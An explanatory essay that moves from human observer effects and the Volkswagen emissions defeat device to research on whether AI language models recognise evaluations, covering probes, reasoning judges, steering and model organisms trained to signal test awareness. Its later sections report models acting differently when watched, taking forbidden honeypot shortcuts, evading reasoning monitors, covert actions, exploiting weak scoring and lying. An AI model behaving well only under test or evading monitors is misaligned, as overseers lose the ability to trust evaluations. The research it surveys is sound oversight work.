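Rahe and colleagues tried to correct for the effect. Their observer recorded that staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions when they should have. They reduced this figure by 24% to estimate a rate of about 53% without an observer. But 2.6 uses per hour is a third less than 3.9, and reducing the 70% by a third would give about 47%. Both calculations assume that the extra uses were on occasions that the observer would have counted, and that staff had as many reasons to clean their hands on mornings with an observer as on mornings without one.

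The correction would not carry over to a different observer, even in the same unit. The observer in the study was a student, but in earlier years, when a hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well did the observing, the recorded rates were 80–85%. An earlier review, *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, covered nine studies and found effects ranging from −6.9% to 65.3%, so hospitals have no standard figure to subtract.

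Cameras may affect people less than human observers do. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies and found that, on average, 15% of participants said a camera had changed their behaviour. The evidence is poor because people may not notice or admit to such changes. Only six of the 28 studies in the review used an objective measure, and their results conflicted.

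### The good subject

Hospital staff know exactly what an auditor wants to see, but participants in many psychology experiments have to guess what the experimenter wants. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that they do guess, and that most of them try to help. He asked some acquaintances to do him a favour and asked other people to take part in an experiment, then told both groups to do five push-ups. The first group typically asked "Why?", while the second asked "Where?"

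Orne wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it unless hypnotized. He gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and said he would come back eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before they did. Orne then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They still tended to carry on for hours, and said afterwards that they had thought it was a test of endurance or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but they show how much people will do for an experimenter.

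Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to its participants. They include campus rumours, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can work out that the researchers expect a change. Orne thought that every experiment has these cues and that people mostly respond to them without realising it.

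He also thought that subtle cues might influence participants more than obvious ones, because someone who sees plainly what the experimenter wants may lean the other way in an effort to be honest. Asking participants afterwards what they had guessed is not reliable. They know that guessing too much could make their results useless, and the experimenter does not want to lose the data, so both have a reason not to pursue the question.

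### Pushing people in both directions

Researchers who cannot remove the cues can try to measure how much the cues could matter. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did this in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018) by adding their own cues. In an investment game, for example, they told some participants that they expected them to invest more than they normally would, and others that they expected them to invest less.

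Let *a* be the average amount people would invest if they did not care what the experimenter wanted. Let *a*⁺ be the average in the group pushed upwards and *a*⁻ the average in the group pushed downwards. Then

*a*⁻ ≤ *a* ≤ *a*⁺

provided that two things are true. People must on average go along with what the experimenter seems to want, and the deliberate push must be at least as strong as the hints already in the experiment.

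The same method puts bounds on the effect of a treatment. Suppose unpaid workers average 8 points when pushed down and 10 when pushed up, and paid workers average 13 and 15. The smallest effect of pay consistent with these results is 13 − 10 = 3 points, and the largest is 15 − 8 = 7. A control group alone would not be enough, because the treatment may itself change what people think the experimenter wants. For example, people in a money-sharing game might give more in one version only because it looks like a test of generosity.

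The researchers ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks. When they told one group that they expected people to do more than normal and another that they expected less, the gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations and was not statistically significant in most tasks. When they used the stronger wording "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, than normal, the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations. In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, with or without extra pay. Based on the mild wording, pay increased their effort by between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. The strong wording gave a much wider range, from 0.23 to 1.21, that still excludes zero.

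De Quidt and colleagues conclude that ordinary demand effects are probably modest. Their conclusion assumes that the mild push is stronger than the hints in a typical experiment, which nobody can check directly because *a* is unobservable. This assumption is plausible for short online games but less obviously true of a laboratory where the participant can see the experimenter's face.

To partly check whether people comply, they ran a further experiment in which people did a task once normally and once with a strong request to respond in a particular way. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% did the opposite. The bounds would be wrong if too many people did the opposite, and other experiments suggest that this can happen. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers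 told participants what to expect. On average, participants moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, but the predicted range for a new study was from 0.89 towards it to 0.46 away from it. Anyone who adapts the method, for example to AI models, should therefore first check which way responses move.

### Cars that recognised an emissions test

A target can respond to a test without knowing what the tester wants. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. In these tests a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds, and nobody needs to steer. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software used steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect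 a test.

When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully and the car met the legal limit. Otherwise it made them less effective, and the car emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on the type of driving. A few days later Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had a type of engine that performed noticeably differently on the road and on the test bench.

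Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap the year before by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW tested the same way generally stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' higher emissions.

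California's regulators then showed the problem in the laboratory too, by repeating one part of the official test over and over. Nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the car kept running.

The engineers who wrote the software knew its purpose, but the car needed only sensors whose readings differed between tests and ordinary driving, and a rule that linked those readings to the engine settings. In that sense, the car registered the test, as the hospital staff did.

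Portable equipment makes a car heavier, which slightly disturbs the measurement, but it does not keep the steering wheel still. The road tests worked because they lacked the signs that the software used to recognize a test. They would have failed if the software could also have detected the portable equipment.

### Questions that change the answer

Sometimes the test gives the target information about the very thing that the tester is asking about. Suppose that a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and its owner asks a friend, "How likely is it that I've won?" Suppose too that every winner would ask this, but only 1 in 100,000 losers would. Among a million ticket holders there would be about one winner who asks and ten losers who ask. By Bayes' rule, the friend should now believe that the owner has won with probability

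0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. The friend has reasoned correctly. But if the owner wanted to know what the friend believed before the question, the answer is too high by a factor of about 90,000.

Asking the friend to ignore the question may not work, since a winner might say that too. A better method is to let a computer choose at random which ticket holders to ask about, and to tell the friend so. Every ticket holder is then equally likely to be chosen, so the question contains no information about who won and the answer should stay at one in a million. This works only if the friend believes the choice was random.

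Surveys can also change people by making them think about a new subject. McCambridge and colleagues suggest that some patients in the studies they reviewed had never considered the subject of a questionnaire, such as a cancer test, until researchers asked about it. Thinking about it could change what the patients did next, even if they didn't know what the researchers hoped to find.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

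Publishing a result can affect people in much the same way as asking a question. Suppose that some voters like to back a winner, so that a candidate's support depends on the published forecast *p*:

support = 0.3 + 0.5*p*

A forecast of 50% would be wrong, because it would produce support of 55%. If the forecaster then published 55%, support would be 57.5%. But a forecast of 60% would be correct, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

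In 1954, Herbert Simon and, in a separate paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecast can come true even when people react to it. For example, if a candidate's support changes continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will match the support that results. Support is at least 0% when the forecast is 0% and at most 100% when the forecast is 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range.

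If support does not vary continuously with the published forecast, there may be no forecast that matches the result. Suppose support is 60% whenever the forecast is below 50%, because supporters rush to help, and 40% whenever the forecast is 50% or more, because they stay at home. No published forecast can then be right, much as Wolpert's device could not correctly answer whether its own conclusion was no.

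Even a forecast that comes true does not show what would have happened without it. If a published forecast of 60% support matches the election result, but support would have been 50% with no forecast, then the forecast is ten points higher than support would otherwise have been. A pollster who wants to predict how people would vote without a forecast has to keep the prediction secret until after the vote.

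To publish an accurate election forecast, a forecaster has to know how voters will react to it, which is difficult to learn without misleading some of them. If two similar districts saw forecasts of 40% and 80%, and support turned out to be 50% and 70%, the forecaster could work out the formula relating support to the forecast, much as two thermometers reveal the original temperature of a cup of water, but both forecasts would have been false.

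## Whether AI models recognise tests

Many language models can tell a test from ordinary use when asked to. Needham, Edkins and colleagues demonstrated this early on in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to classify records of interactions as evaluation or deployment. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, reports that the leading models in that study scored about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people.

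These scores are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. Suppose a method rates three tests 9, 7 and 4, and three ordinary conversations 6, 3 and 2, where a higher rating means more test-like. There are nine ways to pair a test with a conversation, and the test has the higher rating in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a method that rates every test above every conversation gets 1.

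Researchers can look for evaluation awareness by asking the model, by searching its written reasoning for remarks about testing, or by examining its internal activity. These methods often give conflicting results for the same model.

### Asking the model

Asking a model whether it is being tested measures what it can work out once prompted. The question may itself cause the model to recognise the test, by giving it a reason to suspect one. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues add in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) that asking in a separate conversation does not reveal whether the model recognised the test while it was answering the original prompt.

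The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes the Institute's comparison with two earlier Claude models:

| What the Institute measured | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
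| Recognised a single interaction as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A model can score higher on single interactions by answering "evaluation" more readily, including about real conversations, so the rise from 12.5% to 45.5% may not be due only to better recognition of tests. Asking the model which of two conversations is a test avoids this problem because exactly one of them is. On that measure, Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by only 8 percentage points. Opus 4.5 also did better than Sonnet 4.5 with pairs but slightly worse with single interactions, so the single-interaction scores probably depend on more than the ability to tell tests from real conversations.

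### Reading what the model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators usually have another language model, called a judge, search this text for signs that the model thinks it is being tested. This method adds no question to the prompt, but it misses any recognition that the model does not write down, as the figures for Opus 4.6 suggest.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau applied this method to six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave each model 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and collected three answers to each prompt. The judge scored each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. Most of the rest scored 1, for a weak or ambiguous sign,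 and no more than 0.2% of any model's answers scored 2 or 3.

These rates depend partly on the judge's instructions, which were to choose the lower score when in doubt. Donnelly and colleagues used a different judge on another open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and separately counted two kinds of remark that a single rate of "stated awareness" would combine. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model remarked in 43% of cases that it seemed to be answering a test question. On HarmBench, which contains harmful requests, it did so in only 0.5% of cases, but in 14% it suggested that someone was testing how it would behave.

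A model can also be wrong when it says it is being tested. The same model suspected an evaluation in 9.5% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. However, some of those people may have been testing the chatbot, for example by trying to get round its safety rules.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to distinguish between two kinds of input. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in their framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". For each layer, they subtracted the numbers for the evaluation prompt from those for the deployment prompt and averaged the differences across the pairs. This average defines a direction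 in the model's internal activity, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its numbers lie along that direction.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for deployment prompts and (1, 1) for evaluation prompts. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. A new prompt that produced (2.8, 5) would look like a deployment prompt, and one that produced (0.9, 5) would look like an evaluation prompt. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which produce thousands of numbers.

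The researchers tested the probe on MASK prompts and WildChat conversations. In all six models, the best layer gave an AUROC above 0.7. Other layers did much worse, and some scored below 0.5, which means the probe tended to rank the prompts the wrong way round. When the researchers read the last position in the prompt, the probe worked only in the earliest layers of Nemotron, the largest model.

If the probe and the judge detected the same thing, prompts with test-like probe scores should produce more remarks about testing, but they hardly did. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, had an absolute value below 0.19 in every model and layer. In four of the six models, the strongest correlation was no better than randomly chosen directions could produce.

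Part of this weakness comes from the rarity of the remarks. If a share *p* of answers contains a remark, and those answers are exactly the ones with the most test-like probe scores, the correlation is still only

√(3*p*(1 − *p*))

For Nemotron, which made such remarks in 0.17% of answers, this is about 0.07, so a low correlation means very little. For Olmo3-32B, which made them in 6.1% of answers, it is about 0.41, which is high enough for a substantial correlation to appear.

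The researchers also tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity to see how its output changes. In three of the four models they steered, pushing activity towards the evaluation side raised the average judge score by up to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points. The fourth, Qwen3-32B, responded irregularly and often produced nothing. Steering therefore shows that this direction can cause remarks about testing, but not that it does so in normal use, because an artificial push may simply make words about evaluators more likely.

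### Changes with training and size

The developers of the Olmo3 models have published versions from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could look for when the models begin to recognise tests. A base model has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, preference training teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones, and a final stage trains it to reason at length.

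| Stage | Olmo3-7B: answers with any sign of awareness | Olmo3-32B: answers with any sign of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The probe could already separate tests from conversations in the base models. It improved after supervised fine-tuning and then changed little. The directions it found at the three later stages were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 means the same direction). Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

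The low rates for the base models are harder to interpret, since those models answered without reasoning first and had less opportunity to mention a test. The effect of steering grew with each stage in the smaller model, but in the larger one it was strongest in the base version.

A model's size may also affect whether it recognises tests. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They found that the distance between a model's best AUROC and 0.5 grew as a power law of its size, and proposed using this to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models. The power law cannot hold indefinitely because an AUROC cannot exceed 1.

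They also left the Qwen family out of the main analysis. Its results did not rise with size, and its best probes were in unusual layers. They linked this to reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. Leaving out a family that does not fit weakens the claim that the trend holds across families, even if their explanation is right. In Heidari and colleagues' results, stated awareness does not follow size closely. The largest model made the fewest remarks, and the two Qwen models had nearly equal rates.

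As one check, Chaudhary and colleagues gave the same 20-billion-parameter model its prompts in three chat templates, the layouts that mark where each speaker's turn begins. The probe's AUROC was much higher with the developer's standard template than with the other two. If layout alone can change the result this much, the probe may be responding to more than the presence of a test.

### Tests or test formatting

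Benchmarks often use fixed layouts, such as a question with options A to D, while people usually write to chatbots in ordinary prose. A probe trained to distinguish benchmark questions from conversations could therefore succeed by detecting the layout alone. Devbunova investigated this possibility using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

To separate purpose from layout, Devbunova had another language model rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions. She also used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests without the usual layout. One probe learned only from ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary requests, which Devbunova matched for length. Another learned from all four sets of prompts:

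| Prompts | Classified as tests by the usual probe | Classified as tests by the probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output followed the layout of the requests almost perfectly. Rewriting users' requests in a formal, academic tone while keeping their layout barely changed that output.

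The second probe may have reached 100% by learning the style of the dialogue dataset rather than signs of a test, since an opening line from a dialogue contains few such signs. It may also have learned to spot rewritten text, since the rewriting model had worked only on users' requests. Both probes classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, although researchers use these two collections of harmful requests to test safety.

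A proper control would put real test questions and real requests into both layouts, using the same rewriting method for all of them. Researchers would then train the probe on some datasets and test it on others. Heidari and colleagues partly met this standard by building their probe from pairs with matching content, but the prompts they tested it on still differed in topic, style and length.

Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests from steering and speed, and a language model, too, can respond only to signs in its input. Layout is arguably a good sign of a test, but a probe that depends on it will mistake a student's multiple-choice homework for an evaluation and miss a realistic safety test written as an ordinary email. To find out whether the model makes the same mistakes as the probe, researchers need a record of what the model recognised on each prompt.

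### Models trained to leave a sign

Researchers have tried to create such a record by training models to do something harmless and easy to count during tests. Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints in evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that show what kind of data part of a program should receive, such as a whole number. Researchers call a model deliberately given a property for study a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists use.

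In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams took two organisms of this kind and regenerated parts of each model's reasoning until the judge could find no mention of a test. The models still used type hints more often in test-like settings than in matched deployment-like ones, by 7.0% in a Nemotron model and 65.3% in a smaller Qwen model, so they were still distinguishing the two settings.

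Montoya and colleagues trained probes on prompts unrelated to programming, then applied them to programming tasks in which the models' reasoning no longer mentioned tests. The probes did fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 for the Nemotron model and 0.71 for the Qwen model.

In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues reported a harder trial. To get a sign that would work outside programming, they trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol but stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning.

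The model's use of the symbol depended on what it had read about its situation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers, but in only 0.1% when the instructions said that this was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, a safety test, it appeared in 5.0% of answers, rising to 94.3% when the instructions said that this was an evaluation. The symbol therefore did not depend only on a multiple-choice layout, though without such instructions it appeared mainly on exam-like questions and rarely on safety tests.

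Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from internal activity before the model wrote it. Besides probes, they used the Jacobian Lens, which translates internal activity into the words it makes more likely, and an Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about internal activity. They built these tools from the original model, so that none of them could have learned what the symbol meant. These were the AUROCs just before the reasoning began:

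| Tool | WildChat | BBH (reasoning puzzles) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Best of ten probes | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Best Jacobian Lens reading | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Best Activation Oracle reading | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness, and on Triggers every tool performed close to chance. The high scores on BBH are misleading because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. The lower three rows also overstate the tools' performance, because each shows the best of several versions, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the results.

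The direction in the top row uses the same 16 pairs of prompts as Heidari and colleagues' probe. Outside BBH, its predictions were no better than guessing. Yet adding it to the model's activity raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it cut the rate to 0.2%. As with the remarks about testing, researchers could use the direction to change the output but not to predict it.

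This does not necessarily contradict Montoya and colleagues, who compared test-like settings with deployment-like ones. Donnelly and colleagues had to identify which prompts within a single benchmark had triggered the symbol. Those prompts are much more alike, so there are fewer incidental differences that a probe can rely on.

Steering results also suggest that models can recognise tests without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates a direction associated with recognising the situation from one associated with choosing an action. Steering a specially trained model along one of the recognition directions made it behave more as it did in tests, without a matching increase in remarks about testing.

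### Reports on leading models

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. The UK Institute, using its own scenarios, found such remarks in only 2.3% of interactions. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model made fewer such remarks unprompted than other recent models did, but it showed high rates of unstated awareness that it was being tested.

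Claude Opus 4.6 also identified the benchmark it was working on, BrowseComp, which requires models to find obscure facts on the web. Correctly naming a benchmark is stronger evidence of recognition than remarking that something "may be a test", because a model that names a specific benchmark can easily be wrong.

In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the model's BrowseComp scores slightly, after a better cheating detector flagged additional answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. With three more answers flagged, the best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. When several agents worked together, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight of them. A flagged answer does not necessarily mean that the model recognised the test, since a model can come across a leaked answer without knowing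 it is being tested.

In June 2026 Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, reported that Chinese models were catching up with American ones in recognising tests. It used a test developed by Anthropic, in which a model faces a fictional threat to its goals or its continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models had shown almost no evaluation awareness a few months earlier, and that Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (The Next Web) gives scores of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

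DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. This differs slightly from recognising a test, because people also ask chatbots for help with fiction. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness of being tested in most open models on scenarios of this type. Removing instructions for a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

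OpenAI tracks a broader behaviour that it calls metagaming. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts metagaming as verbalised when a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade or reward its work. A model could do this in deployment too, for instance if it expected the user to rate its answer. OpenAI has warned that metagaming may not stay legible in written reasoning as training continues.

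According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations. An increase from one model to the next does not establish that, but if a model can evade monitors, a low count of remarks about being tested is less reassuring.

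### Whether the three methods measure one thing

The evidence so far suggests that how often a model remarks unprompted that it is being tested and how well it recognises tests when asked do not rise and fall together. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings, but both rose with the temperature, so a table could convert one reading into the other. No table could do this for the two measures of test recognition, because one fell between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 while the other rose.

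The methods may still measure related things, since both the probe's accuracy and the rate of remarks increased in the Olmo models after supervised fine-tuning. Plausibly, asking measures an ability, while written reasoning shows how often a model both uses that ability and mentions it. A probe finds information inside the model that the model may not use in its answer.

Researchers also lack an independent standard for checking the methods, such as the artificial stars that revealed each astronomer's timing error. The § symbol comes closest, but Donnelly and colleagues relied partly on its agreement with the original model's written remarks to show that it tracked recognition. The symbol agreed only with remarks about test questions, and it was slightly less likely to appear where the original model wrote that someone might be testing its behaviour.

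Until there is a better standard, a rate of evaluation awareness means little without a description of how it was measured. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's rates range from 11% for unprompted remarks in the UK Institute's tests to nearly 80% on Neo Research's scenarios.

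## Whether recognising a test changes what an AI model does

A model can recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway, just as a driver already under the speed limit can notice a camera without slowing down. To measure the effect of recognition, researchers have to compare how the same model behaves on the same task when it recognises the test and when it doesn't. This is difficult because most ways of adding or removing recognition also change something else.

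The results so far conflict. In May 2026 Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff reported that open models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their answers. At about the same time, Aranguri and Bloom concluded that such awareness makes models look safer than they are. OpenAI has said that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In November 2026 two OpenAI researchers reported that models behaved worse in tests than in real use.

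### Editing a model's written reasoning

Knecht and colleagues gave eight open models 500 items from each of four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, scenarios where misbehaving would help the model reach a goal, moral dilemmas and political statements.

To add awareness of testing, the researchers took reasoning that did not mention it, inserted a sentence about being evaluated, and let the model continue. Any inserted sentence might disturb the reasoning, so for comparison they also inserted sentences about the model's own thinking that were unrelated to evaluation. To remove awareness, they cut the reasoning off just before its first remark about testing and had the model try again from there until it finished without mentioning testing.

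They measured the effect with Cohen's ω, which compares two sets of answers. If *p* is the share of answers in a category without the remark and *q* is the share with it, then

ω = √( Σ (*q* − *p*)² / *p* )

where Σ means adding up over all the categories. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one. Suppose a model says yes to half of all questions, and a remark about testing raises this to 53%:

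ω = √(0.03²/0.5 + 0.03²/0.5) = 0.06

This was the largest average effect across the models on any benchmark when the researchers inserted the sentence about a third of the way through the reasoning. Removing remarks had an effect of at most 0.12, equivalent to a change from 50% to 56%. Runs in which a model remarked on testing unprompted differed from runs in which it did not by at most 3.7 percentage points, mainly on harmful requests.

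The sentence's effect depended on where it appeared. At the very start of the reasoning, it moved answers about politics 11.3 percentage points towards taking no position (ω = 0.27). A third of the way through, it had almost no effect on them (ω = 0.01). Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early, so a later remark about testing accompanies the answer without causing it.

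The averages also hid larger effects in individual models. GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers on the political benchmark, while the other models that changed moved towards taking no position. On harmful requests, most of the effect came from Qwen3-32B.

A small ω can be misleading when the behaviour is rare, and these models seldom gave harmful answers in the first place. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are harmful and a remark about testing eliminates all of them. Then

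ω = √(0.01²/0.01 + 0.01²/0.99) ≈ 0.10

which counts as a small effect, although a safety tester would have missed every harmful answer. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks left little room for models to become safer. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about moral and political questions, where answers could move either way, than about rare and dangerous behaviour.

### Evidence that awareness makes models look safer

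Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026) came from the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. Bharadwaj summarises it as finding that newer open models more often remark that they are being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. Donnelly and colleagues describe the finding more cautiously, saying that such remarks often correlate with safer behaviour.

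A correlation between mentioning a test and behaving safely could arise without any observer effect. A crudely worded request for a bomb recipe looks like a test and is also easy to recognise as harmful, so a model might remark on the test and refuse the request for separate reasons. Bharadwaj points to a comparison that avoids some of these problems, between Olmo-3-32B-Think and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, which share the same training data and differ only in some additional training. But that training could have made the newer model both safer and more likely to mention tests.

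Aranguri and Bloom also intervened on the reasoning directly, but only with one model, Kimi K2.5, on one benchmark of dangerous requests, FORTRESS. Knecht and colleagues included Kimi K2.5 among their eight models and found almost no effect on its answers to a different set of harmful requests. Since both studies tested the same model, the disagreement must come from the requests or the details of the method.

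Schoen and colleagues (2025) used similar edits to study covert actions, in which a model does something it should not and hides it. Donnelly and colleagues report that adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions. The type of task may matter more than the editing technique, because an agent that can hide its actions has more to gain from knowing whether someone is watching than a model giving an opinion on a moral dilemma.

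Some evidence also suggests that awareness can affect behaviour without appearing in the reasoning. In *Models that know how evaluations are designed score safer* (2026), Deckenbach and colleagues studied models that had learned about evaluations in training. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this knowledge may make models safer even when they never mention being evaluated. The type-hint models that Montoya and colleagues studied show that this is possible, but they were trained to behave differently in tests, so they cannot show how often ordinary models do it.

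### Changing the model's internal activity

Steering can alter a model's awareness of a test even when the model does not put that awareness into words. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) describe *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* as the first quantitative study of how test awareness affects behaviour. They used probes to find internal activity associated with this awareness, then steered several open models towards or away from it. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change differed between models.

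Another early result came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes it in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic's researchers looked for features (interpretable patterns in a model's internal activity) that had become more prominent during alignment training. Many seemed to concern fake or fictional content. When the researchers steered against a feature for "fake or suspicious content", the model mentioned being tested far less often and behaved worse.

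Hobbhahn considers this exactly what one would expect if the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. But a feature that responds to suspicious content could also help a model notice that a real user's request is suspicious, so suppressing it might make the model behave worse in deployment too. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to suppress the feature on requests that are suspicious but do not look like tests.

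Researchers can make the test more realistic instead of interfering with the model. Anthropic tried two ways of doing this in Petri, its tool for automated alignment audits, and most models misbehaved at broadly similar rates with and without them. If these models had been behaving better because they recognised the tests, more realistic tests should have produced more misbehaviour.

Several models took fewer harmful actions on their own initiative in the more realistic tests. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the added mundane material made the honeypots, which are tempting opportunities to misbehave, easier to miss. The same problem could affect the results for models whose rates stayed the same, since a model that recognised fewer tests but also noticed fewer opportunities might show no overall change.

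### Adding one line to the prompt

The largest recent effect comes from a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which peralice (2026) published on the forum LessWrong in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The task was a honeypot in which the model could get a good result by taking a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, peralice began the prompt with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

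| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Four days earlier, peralice had written that current models did not change their behaviour in this way. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Because such measurements are expensive, peralice tested only the line that had seemed most telling in the earlier work, and that line is very unlike anything that normally appears in a prompt. peralice originally called the post "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", but changed the title after another researcher's comment raised doubts about that interpretation.

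Other results in the post count against the idea that a model cheats less when told about a test just because it is more honest in general. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of honeypots that peralice was helping to develop, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But on a programming task with accidental flaws in its scoring, it moved work outside the part of the program that the scorer timed and tuned its solution to the examples used for scoring. In peralice's judgement, it lied and exploited weak scoring about as often overall as Opus 5.5.

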